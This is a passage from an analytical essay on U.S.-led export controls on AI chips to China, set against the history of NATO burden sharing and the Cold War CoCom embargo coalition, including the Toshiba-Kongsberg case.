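Trump announced in late 2025 that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, a seller had to show that American customers would not face shortages, and could ship to China no more than half the volume it sold domestically. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. Because this testing brought the chips into the country from Taiwan,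 the government could collect a 25 percent tariff on them.

By May 11, 2026, U.S. officials had approved the sale to China of 879,868 chips, counting Nvidia H200s and a comparable AMD processor. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) takes these figures from a House Foreign Affairs Committee release. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of licensing, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

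Far fewer chips arrived. Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing was now the obstacle, having set up its own case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that it also made companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and some 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

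Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended October 25, about 2 percent of its revenue. At $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. If so, either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sales, or the figure of 600,000, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high. On November 17 the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

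American officials have given several reasons for the sales. The Commerce Department points to the security conditions attached to each licence. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. He also tied the H20 decision to talks over rare earths. Beijing seems to take the argument about dependence seriously, since it limits H200 imports for that reason.

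Selling older chips to China is also compatible with asking allies to withhold chipmaking equipment. A chip is out of date within a few years, whereas a lithography machine can make chips for a decade or more, and a Chinese company that buys an H200 has less need for a Huawei processor. But Washington weakened this defence by approving the sale of almost 880,000 chips and leaving Beijing to limit the number.

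The current rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and is stricter in other ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing controls by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than the computing power of roughly 750 H200s. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Direct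 H200 sales to China are still reviewed case by case, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica, and its own companies now need licences that their American competitors there do not.

### What denial is worth

How much an ally should give up also depends on how far a shortage of chips holds China back. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The controls were meant to produce a shortage of good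 chips, but a comparison of two sites cannot show how much of the gap they caused.

Such a gap may matter less than it seems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips, have driven most of the recent growth in what AI models can do. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations in roughly eleven months at about a third of peak speed, and several Chinese companies have received about that many chips. But researchers also need compute for the many experiments that lead to better algorithms before the final training run, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

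The two findings can be compared using an estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with a fourteenth of the computing power could match a given model about a year and a half later, if it had equally good algorithms. It would still be able to serve fewer users than the developer with more computing power, whose algorithms would also improve.

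Whether that lead is worth several billion euros in lost exports depends on what a government expects AI to do in the meantime. An American official who thinks eighteen months could decide a military contest will want to withhold every machine, while a Dutch official who expects AI to spread slowly through ordinary business will want to withhold far fewer. Better customs data or a larger investment fund would not change either official's mind.

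### Where the four views part

The four views lead to different expectations about questions that past and present coalitions can help to answer.

- **Do allies cut their effort when others add to theirs?** They should if they are free riding and efforts add up. A government that follows its own view of the danger should hardly react, and one in a weakest-link arrangement should match the others.
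- **What held past coalitions together?** CoCom, the committee through which Western governments controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, lasted more than forty years. American threats, American rewards or a shared fear could each explain that, and each would suggest a different policy now.
- **Who breaks ranks?** If costs drive decisions, it should be the countries that trade most with the target. If compulsion works, it should be those that depend least on the leader, and if exclusive benefits do, those with another supplier.
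- **How much leaks now, and through whom?** If most restricted goods reach China through smugglers and countries outside the coalition, the loyalty of the Dutch and Japanese governments matters less than the argument in Washington suggests.
- **Which rules helped?** A coalition troubled by cheating needs inspection and penalties. One that disagrees about terms needs a way to revise its list, and perhaps a way to compensate the members that lose most from it.

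## Do members of military alliances free ride?

Economists have tested the free-riding theory on NATO more than on any other coalition, partly because its members' contributions are easy to compare. NATO's yearly tables of military spending have followed a common definition since 1963 (NATO, 2026). Early tests compared large allies with small ones. Later researchers asked whether an ally spends less when the others spend more, which is a more direct test of free riding.

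### Large allies and small ones

Olson and Zeckhauser used 1964 figures to rank 14 members by gross national product (GNP), the total income of a country's residents, and by the share of GNP they spent on defence. The United States came first on both lists and spent 9 percent. Luxembourg came last on both and spent 1.7 percent. The rank correlation between the lists was 0.49, where 1 means they have the same order, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A correlation this high would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

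Two countries strongly affect the correlation between economy size and defence share. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest defence share, because it was fighting to keep its African colonies. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73. Without the United States, it falls to 0.36, which could well be due to chance with only 13 countries.

The American figure is also hard to interpret, because the United States had reasons to arm that had little to do with NATO. *Free-riding in alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015) points out that the United States has troops in 150 countries and about 80 percent of the world's aircraft carriers, while Denmark has few military interests beyond northern Europe and the North Atlantic. The United States would have spent a larger share of its income on defense than Denmark even without an alliance, so the gap does not show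 that Denmark was free riding.

Olson and Zeckhauser made a second comparison that avoids part of this problem. Members paid for shared depots and pipelines by agreed percentages, and in 1960 the smaller members contributed larger shares of their income than the big ones did (the correlation between size and share was −0.54). Relative to national income, Norway's contribution was seven times America's. Differences in fear cannot easily explain why the pattern reversed, since the same countries faced the same Soviet Union. Private benefits might explain it, because the depots stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries.

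Sandler and Murdoch reviewed the earlier tests and found a significant correlation between NATO members' size and their military spending from 1950 to 1966, but almost none afterwards. They attribute the change to NATO's strategy. At first the alliance planned to answer any Soviet attack with nuclear weapons, so a small country could add nothing that mattered to the American arsenal.

In 1967 NATO adopted "flexible response", under which it would meet an attack with matching force and escalate only if necessary. Allies now needed troops as well as missiles, and a country that neglected its army might attract an attack as the alliance's weak point. Border troops also bring more private benefits than missiles do, so each ally had more reason to pay for its own defence. The timing fits this explanation, but the American defence burden also fell in the 1970s as the Vietnam War ended, which would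 have weakened the correlation under any strategy.

Sandler and Murdoch then tested the 1990s themselves and found no significant correlation in any year. They also estimated each ally's share of NATO's benefits by averaging its shares of the alliance's GDP, population and exposed borders, and compared the result with its share of military spending. In 1990 France paid 8.5 percent of the spending and received an estimated 6.4 percent of the benefit, while the Netherlands paid and received about 1.5 percent. Across the alliance, shares of spending and benefit did not differ systematically in any year of the decade. Sandler and Murdoch acknowledge that weighting the three measures equally is a guess, and tests on 15 to 18 countries could miss a moderate tendency.

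The widest test, *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley 2021), covers 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. It compared changes in members' military spending with their shares of the alliance's combined GDP, and found little evidence that members with small shares free ride. An average over so many alliances could hide free riding in a few of them. Even so, the exploitation of large allies by small ones now looks like a feature of NATO's first two decades rather than a general rule.

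### Whether allies spend less when others spend more

Comparing countries by size tests free riding only indirectly, because a small country may spend little for many reasons. Plümper and Neumayer instead studied how 12 smaller NATO members changed their military spending in response to the superpowers between 1956 and 1988. They measured the growth of each country's spending rather than its level, because lasting differences such as colonies, conscription or Germany's history affect growth much less.

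They estimated how much each ally's spending grew when American spending grew by 1 percent, and how much it grew when Soviet spending grew by 1 percent in years when the Soviet Union was increasing its spending faster than the United States. They called an ally a free rider if the two figures added up to less than 1.

Only Portugal passed, with a score of about 1.1. West Germany scored about 0.6, although it might have passed under one alternative calculation. Norway scored about 0.5, and Britain, Canada and Turkey scored below zero. An ally's size made no difference to its score. Excluding Portugal, allies that bordered the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact or lay within 150 miles of it by sea free rode less than the others.

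Under this strict standard, a government that ignored the American budget and based its spending on its own view of the danger would score near zero and count as a free rider, even though it took no advantage of American spending. On a narrower reading of the same estimates, the free riders are the allies that slowed their own spending when American spending grew faster. The Netherlands, Belgium, France and Turkey did this. Canada, Italy and Portugal sped theirs up, and the remaining five hardly reacted.

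*A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, 2024) estimates how 27 allies respond to each other's defense spending, using data up to 2021. Its model predicts each country's spending from its income, its population, its spending the year before and its allies' spending, with more weight on allies whose capitals are close. The model implies that if all the other allies permanently raise their spending by 1 percent, the remaining ally spends 0.21 to 0.31 percent less after 15 years than it otherwise would.

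Earlier models left out the country's own spending in the previous year, which caused two errors. First, they overstated the immediate reaction about threefold, at 0.046 percent instead of 0.016 percent. Military budgets change slowly because governments cannot quickly dismiss soldiers or cancel orders, and the models wrongly counted some of this persistence as an effect of the allies' behaviour. Second, they missed the later effect, in which each small cut lowers the starting point for the next year's budget and the reductions accumulate.

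In the long run, an ally spends slightly less when the others spend more. Suppose an ally spends $10 billion a year and the others together spend $1.4 trillion, roughly NATO's recent total. If the others permanently add 1 percent, or $14 billion a year, the ally eventually spends $21 million to $31 million a year less, about a fifth of a cent for each dollar the others add. In the simplest version of the 1966 model, the ally would cut a full dollar for each dollar the others add, until it spent nothing.

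An ally's reaction matters more when the others raise their spending by a large amount. NATO's total spending rose by 23 percent after inflation between 2022 and 2025, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). If that rise lasts, the estimate implies that an average ally will eventually spend about 4 to 6 percent less than it otherwise would. For a country that spends 2 percent of GDP on defence, this is about 0.1 percent of GDP, far less than the current differences in spending between allies.

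Kuokštytė and Kuokštis found similar results when they left out the United States, added Russian military spending, or controlled for American pressure, which they measured by what allies pay towards hosting American troops. But their data end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and a government at greater risk may react differently to its allies' spending.

How much allies free ride also depends on what the money buys. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, divided defense spending from 1991 to 2022 into four categories. They found the most free riding in equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, then personnel, then infrastructure. An American fighter squadron can fly to defend Belgium, so Belgium can buy fewer aircraft of its own, but a runway in Texas is of no use to Belgium. Allies free ride most where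 one country's contribution can replace another's, as the sum rule predicts.

### The rise since 2014

Nearly all European allies' military budgets have risen together since 2014. This suggests that free riding isn't the main influence on allied budgets. If it were, the increases should have been hard to sustain, because each country's extra spending gives the others a reason to spend less.

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that members should spend 2 percent of GDP on defence, and most members ignored the guideline. In 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, only three of the 27 allies with armed forces met it, and allied leaders promised at a summit in Wales to do better. By 2022 seven of 29 had reached 2 percent, according to CSIS. NATO announced in March 2026 that every ally had reported at least 2 percent for 2025.

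That announcement was premature. It relied on governments' spending plans, which NATO replaced in July with official spending data. *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (Bayer, 2026) reported that Albania had spent 1.48 percent of GDP, Slovenia 1.57 percent and the Czech Republic 1.86 percent. Twelve others had only just passed the target, according to *Defence Spending* (2026) by the Estonian research centre ICDS. The corrected count is 28 of 31, still a large increase from three of 27.

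At The Hague in 2025, the NATO allies set a higher goal of spending 5 percent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 percent must go to core defence, such as troops and weapons, and up to 1.5 percent can go to related items such as cyber security and protecting infrastructure. Each government must submit a yearly plan, and the allies will review progress in 2029. The Star's *Analysis-NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) reports that Spain obtained an exemption and refuses to spend more than 2.1 percent.

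NATO's European members and Canada are together expected to spend 2.53 percent of GDP on core defence in 2026. Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026) forecasts an average of only 2.5 percent for members other than the United States in 2030, which would leave most of the pledged increase for the last five years before the deadline. Leaders also risk little by signing a pledge that falls due a decade later, since few of them will still be in office.

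### Threat, pressure and a published target

Proximity to Russia best explains which NATO allies spend most. In 2026 the four allies that spend the largest share of GDP on core defence are Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland, which all border Russia and spend between 4.7 and 5.3 percent. Belgium, Italy and Portugal spend about 2 percent. Greece comes fifth, at 3.65 percent, largely because of its rivalry with Turkey. It was the only ally whose spending did not outpace inflation between 2022 and 2025.

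The Baltic states are a notable counterexample to the prediction that smaller allies spend smaller shares of GDP on defence. Sandler and Murdoch estimated in 2000 that admitting them to NATO would make burden sharing noticeably more unequal, assuming that new members would keep spending the same share of GDP as before. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined in 2004, and now spend larger shares of GDP on defence than the United States does.

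Russia also explains much of the timing of the spending increases. European members and Canada raised their spending by 33 percent after inflation in the eight years to 2022, or about 4 percent a year. In the next three years, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they raised it by 54 percent, or about 15 percent a year.

The effect of American pressure is harder to separate from that of the war. President Trump complained about allied spending throughout his first term, when that spending grew slowly. In 2025, his first year back in office, European and Canadian spending grew by more than 19 percent, but Deutsche Welle reports that it had grown just as fast the year before. Some governments may already have been preparing for his return. If so, they were behaving as the free-riding model predicts, because an ally that expects less help from the leader has reason to buy more defence itself.

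The target mattered mostly for governments that felt less threatened. DW found that ten allies reported between 2.00 and 2.05 percent for 2025. These countries differ widely in geography and politics, and they would not have ended up so close to the same number if each had set its budget purely by its own view of the danger. Canada was one of the ten, after raising its yearly spending by about $19 billion since 2022, more than any ally except the United States and Germany.

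Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic were also among the ten, and all three later turned out to have missed the target. Finance ministries seem to have aimed for the lowest figure that would meet it. The target had existed since 2006 with little effect, so it probably took the war, and perhaps Trump, to create serious consequences for missing it.

Blankenship (2024) argues in *Managing the Dilemmas of Alliance Burden Sharing* that threats to abandon allies work best when the leader also promises to protect those that comply. An ally that expects the United States to leave whatever it does has no reason to comply, and may look for protection elsewhere or build nuclear weapons. He also argues that publicly criticising allies that miss their targets does not work.

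Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon pushed West Germany and South Korea to do more for their own defence. Congress was demanding large troop withdrawals in the 1960s and 1970s, which made the presidents' threats to bring troops home easier to believe. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that a large ally could credibly threaten to stop contributing, but a president can threaten to bring home some troops without giving up the whole alliance.

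Both countries also faced a dangerous neighbour, so these cases are limited evidence of what American pressure can do alone. Blankenship notes that in the same decades the United States found it much harder to persuade NATO members that did not border the Warsaw Pact. He concludes that pressure works best on allies of moderate size that feel threatened, such as South Korea or Poland. France had its own nuclear weapons and West Germany between it and the Soviet bloc, and it left NATO's military command in 1966 despite American objections. American pressure may therefore have added to the effect of fear but not have worked without it.

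The current administration has also used threats. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that America's "annual NATO dues" would depend on other countries meeting their targets. If he meant NATO's common budget, the threat is small, because America pays about 15 percent of €4.6 billion, or roughly €700 million. In the same speech he announced a six-month review of American bases in Europe. The review is more serious, because Estonia or Poland would find American soldiers much harder to replace than that money.

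### From military budgets to lost exports

The evidence about which contributions allies cut applies fairly well to chip controls. It suggests that the Netherlands has little scope to free ride on controlling extreme ultraviolet machines, because no other country can withhold them, but that transit countries may each leave cargo inspections to the others.

However, the reaction among NATO members built up over 15 years, and the wider controls on chips are only four years old. The coalition could be in the early stages of a slow decline that nobody would notice yet.

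NATO's spending target would be difficult to copy for export controls. Spending two percent of GDP costs rich and poor countries a similar share of their income, but banning the same exports can cost some countries a much larger share than others. A ban on selling chipmaking tools to China would cost the Dutch economy proportionally far more than the American one. Governments could set different rules for each country so that all bear a similar burden, but they would first have to measure that burden.

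The cost of export restraint is harder to measure than military spending. NATO can check military spending against government accounts, but the cost of export restraint is the revenue from sales that never took place. To estimate it, officials must guess what Chinese customers would have ordered, at what price, and whether ASML sold the same machine to someone else. The companies know most about this, and they gain from a high estimate. Even with military spending, which NATO has measured under a common definition for decades, three allies fell below a threshold that they had reported meeting a few months earlier.

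Military spending is also easier to justify to voters than export controls. Most of it pays a country's own soldiers or companies, and even imported aircraft protect the country that buys them. When ASML loses an order because of export controls, the Netherlands gets no new jobs in return. Dutch voters may therefore accept an increase in the defence budget more readily than a smaller loss of exports, so Europe's rearmament is weak evidence that its governments would accept tighter chip controls.

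Rearmament might make those controls harder to obtain. Blankenship argues that Washington protects its allies partly in return for other favours, including their participation in American sanctions, and that allies able to defend themselves have less reason to grant them. He expects a more self-reliant Europe to be harder to recruit against China. *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, a review of his book in The National Interest, goes further and describes unequal burden sharing as a conscious American choice. If that is right, Washington accepted some of what Americans call free riding in return for influence over decisions such as whom ASML may supply, and it would lose some of that influence if the allies reached their target for 2035.

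## What CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement achieved

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the closest precedent for the chip coalition. From January 1950 to March 1994, Western governments used it to agree on what their companies could sell to the Soviet Union, its allies and China. Members contributed by giving up exports rather than by supplying soldiers, so some of the difficulties of drawing lessons from NATO don't apply to CoCom.

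### How the committee worked

CoCom's founders were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. West Germany, Canada, Norway and Denmark joined within months, and Japan in 1953. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), CoCom had no treaty and probably no written founding agreement. Members had no legal duty to follow its decisions, and it could not punish a government that ignored them. It also worked in secret. German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

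CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members rarely argued about the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use goods, such as computers and jet engines, which have both civilian and military uses. Members embargoed some of these, limited the quantity of others, and allowed sales of the rest if the seller's government monitored how the buyer used them.

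A French company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Soviet hospital applied to the French government, which could send the request to CoCom members' representatives at their weekly meeting in Paris. They were supposed to decide within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension, and any member could block the sale by objecting. France could still go ahead by declaring a "national interest exception", but governments did this only about a dozen times in CoCom's first 30 years. More often they settled awkward cases privately or never submitted them. Britain, for example, first raised its plan to sell Harrier fighter jets to China directly with allied leaders.

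Members also had to agree unanimously to change the lists. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), by a panel of American experts, approved of this rule for adding items but not for removing them. One member's objection could keep a control in place after most members had stopped believing in it, and those members might then enforce it carelessly.

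### Who asked for exceptions

The value of the exceptions CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, roughly a tenfold increase after inflation. The United States had the longest national control list and a reputation as the strictest member, yet it accounted for about half of the exceptions approved between 1971 and 1975 (2,178 of 4,423). The American share by value was smaller, at $55 million of the $214 million in 1977.

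The United States was also behind nearly all the refusals. It had objected to 30 of the 31 requests that CoCom rejected in 1977. Over 1976 and 1977, CoCom rejected 67 of the allies' 1,268 requests and none of the 876 from the United States.

Europeans often saw this as hypocrisy. Some French officials suspected that members blocked a rival's sale until their own companies could offer the same product. A more innocent explanation is that American companies led the world in computers, which needed exceptions more often than almost anything else, so they had more reason to ask for them.

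American companies may also have been more likely to ask permission before selling. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes the case of Cyril Bath, an American company that applied in 1976 to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then reversed its decision because the Soviets could get similar presses from France, and took the case to CoCom. Investigators found that the French had exported their presses without asking CoCom. The French never admitted this, so CoCom turned the American company down.

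CoCom's exception statistics show only which countries asked for exceptions. A country that never applied might have enforced the controls strictly or evaded them secretly. The National Academies panel looked in Europe and Asia for evidence that Washington used exceptions to gain an unfair commercial advantage, and found none.

American policy still did some damage to CoCom. In July 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, then reversed the decision nine months later. German officials told OTA that such episodes did not help CoCom. Their complaint resembles that of allied officials who now doubt Washington's commitment because it allows Nvidia to sell chips to China.

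After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for sales of generally embargoed goods to the Soviet Union. By 1987 most American requests for exceptions concerned China, which Washington no longer regarded as a threat comparable to the Soviet Union.

### Whether American aid held CoCom together

OTA attributed CoCom's creation and early survival to the "enormous economic leverage" of the United States. Its figures, from the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, show how much aid Western Europe had to lose. The table shows them alongside the number of items on the embargo list.

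| Year | Items on the list | US economic and military aid to Western Europe | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 86 (November) | $6.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 1951 | 270 (November) | $2.9 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 1952 | 285 (January) | $2.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 1954 | 170 (August) | $2.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 1955 | no count | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion |

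In 1951 Congress used allies' dependence on American aid to make an explicit threat. The Battle Act told the president to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the Communist bloc, unless ending it would clearly harm American security. No president ever ended aid under the act. American officials often agreed to an ally's exception in CoCom, which gave the president grounds for continuing the aid. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat had worked or whether officials had avoided a confrontation.

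The Korean War, which began in June 1950, explains members' cooperation in CoCom better than U.S. aid does. Their control list more than tripled between 1949 and 1952, while aid fell by over 60 percent. After the armistice in July 1953, members cut the list from 265 items in March 1954 to 170 that August, although the United States was still sending Western Europe over $2 billion a year in military aid. By July 1958 the list had 118 items.

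This evidence has weaknesses. One entry on the list might cover a single chemical and another a whole class of machines. Military aid also rose from nothing in 1949 to $2.9 billion in 1953, so European governments that feared an attack still had a lot of aid to lose.

Aid cannot explain CoCom's later history, however. The list stayed at around 150 items from the mid-1960s to 1976, and the committee lasted almost four decades after 1955. OTA found that members used it for their own purposes. Japan could cite the list when Moscow or Beijing asked for sensitive ships or machinery. Some West German officials thought that without CoCom the Japanese would be less careful about sales to Eastern Europe, which did not threaten Japan.

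In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argued that U.S. allies accepted a broad embargo in 1950 because the Korean War made a wider war seem possible, not because Washington coerced them. Washington was reluctant to carry out its threats against the allies because it needed them in NATO. When fear of a wider war eased, CoCom settled on a narrower embargo of militarily useful goods, which the allies were willing to control anyway.

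Mastanduno argues that CoCom's later strength depended on American leadership. Cooperation was better when the United States kept strict rules at home, did the technical work and could explain why an item mattered militarily. It weakened in the 1970s, when the United States was itself seeking many exceptions. This account fits the growth and shrinking of the control list better than the aid figures do, and it implies that the leader's own conduct matters more than its threats.

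### Two quarrels over Soviet pipelines

In 1962 the Soviet Union was building an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe and buying large steel pipe from the West. The United States wanted to stop the sales but knew that Britain would object in CoCom, so it took the proposal to NATO, which passed an embargo that November. West Germany, which depended most on American protection, made its companies cancel existing contracts. Britain ignored the embargo, and the United States could not stop sales by Italy or Japan, which was not in NATO. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe-making. Many European officials suspected that the real American aim was to protect its oil companies from cheap Soviet oil.

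In 1982, European governments backed their firms against American sanctions over a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. President Reagan had banned American companies from selling the Soviet Union oil and gas equipment after the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981. In June 1982 he extended the ban to European-built turbines of General Electric design and to the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company. The French government ordered the subsidiary to deliver its compressors. European leaders also pointed out that American farmers were still selling grain to Moscow, since Reagan had lifted Carter's grain embargo in 1981.

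Washington got little more than joint studies of East-West trade in return for lifting its penalties. Even West Germany had refused to give way this time, and the pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984.

The same governments tightened CoCom despite the dispute. In January 1982 they held its first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years. By 1985 they had added robots, certain machine tools and semiconductor manufacturing equipment to the list. They also ended a ten-year argument over computers by agreeing to keep the powerful ones on the list and drop the weaker ones.

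The National Academies panel attributed the difference to the purpose of the controls. The allies accepted that Western dual-use technology could strengthen the Soviet military, but they did not accept that CoCom should punish Moscow for its conduct in Poland. They defied pressure over Poland but agreed in negotiations to tighter controls meant to limit Soviet military strength.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

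The Soviet Union learned from John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, that the Americans could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. It wanted machines that could cut smoother propeller blades, but CoCom banned the sale of any that could move a cutting tool along more than two axes at once.

A Soviet trading organisation, Tekmashimport, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics company Toshiba held a 50.8 percent stake. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis milling machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. The trading house C. Itoh handled the export. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, supplied the computers that guided the machines, along with the software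 for designing propellers.

Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for less advanced machines. Both governments approved the exports, and the machines went to a Leningrad shipyard. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) also lists a second sale, of four five-axis machines worth $10.7 million, which Toshiba Machine disguised as drilling equipment. All of them were running by late 1984.

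Accounts differ on how the sales were discovered. In the Japanese version, the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office demanded money in 1985 for his silence and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had worked out from a series of clues that the sales had taken place. The public learned of the sales only in April 1987, from a Detroit newspaper.

Because of the delay, Japan's three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired, so a Tokyo court could convict Toshiba Machine and two executives only of supplying parts and software afterwards. It fined the company 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave the executives suspended sentences of ten months and a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

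The other consequences were more serious. MITI barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to Communist countries for a year, which King's College London estimates cost the company over $100 million. MITI also banned C. Itoh for three months from selling machine tools to those countries. The chairman and the president of Toshiba, Toshiba Machine's parent company, resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and charged its manager.

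Members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate voted to ban all Toshiba products for two to five years, which would have cost the company billions of dollars a year in sales. In July 1987 Japan's trade minister went to Washington and promised reforms, including doubling the export-control staff from 40 to 80 (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Sale 'Criminal,' Japanese Says*). Japan then raised the maximum prison sentence for export-control violations from three years to five and extended the time limit for prosecution to five years.

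This pressure worked much better than the pipeline sanctions had. One difference is that Japan had already accepted the rule, so Washington was demanding that it enforce its own law. Toshiba also stood to lose far more business in the United States than it could gain from its sales to Leningrad.

The sales were mainly leakage, in the terms used for the chip coalition, because both companies lied to their governments. There was also some under-contribution. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the American licensing office had 488. A Japanese newspaper reported that a MITI memo had advised Toshiba Machine on how to get round the rules. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, writes that Kongsberg had been working since the early 1970s with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment. Those governments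 opened investigations and found further offences.

Nobody has established how much damage the sales did. A Pentagon official told reporters that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to regain its advantage over Soviet submarines. A congressman told the Japanese minister that the navy needed 30 more submarines at $1 billion each. Bown cites an estimate of $8 billion for new tracking technology, and King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion. American officials disagreed about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before the machines arrived. If they had, the sales did less harm than any of these figures implies.

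But even a cost of $1 billion would be more than 30 times what the Soviets paid for the eight machines. Toshiba Machine kept the revenue while American taxpayers bore most of the cost, so a company's own interests are a poor safeguard against such a sale.

In August 1988 Congress passed a trade law with weaker penalties for the two companies than the Senate had first wanted, partly because the American military was buying Kongsberg's missiles. For future violations, the law let the government ban a foreign company's products and sue it for the cost of restoring American defences. Bown points out that harsher penalties make an ally less willing to add a new product to the common list, because its own companies could then face them. CoCom ended before anyone could see whether this would happen.

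### Countries outside CoCom

The Soviet Union could also buy through countries outside CoCom. The National Academies panel called the tracking of goods sent to third countries "the weakest link" in the system. From 1984 CoCom members asked other governments to adopt similar controls, and the United States offered easier licensing to those that did. That easier licensing was an early version of the exclusive benefit that supporters of a compute club propose.

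Buyers could get American licences fairly easily even if their government had not agreed to control exports. Taiwan had no agreement and no formal export controls, but in 1989 it received 4,960 American licences for goods worth $12 billion and was refused only 12, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). South Korea, which had signed an agreement, received 4,017 licences and no refusals. Its licences took 11 days on average, compared with 17 for Taiwan's. The National Academies called the American threat to restrict sales "hollow". American companies wanted these markets, and the customers could buy elsewhere.

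### How much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union

Official assessments of CoCom were cautiously favourable. OTA concluded in 1979 that it had worked "with reasonable success" for nearly 30 years, and the 1987 panel judged it "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". OTA also asked officials and business people in Europe and Japan whether things would be different without CoCom, and they generally answered "yes, but not much". They expected governments to restrict weapons anyway, and the Soviet Union had too little to sell in return for large amounts of Western technology. Many of them wanted to export more, so they had some reason to play down the effect of the controls.

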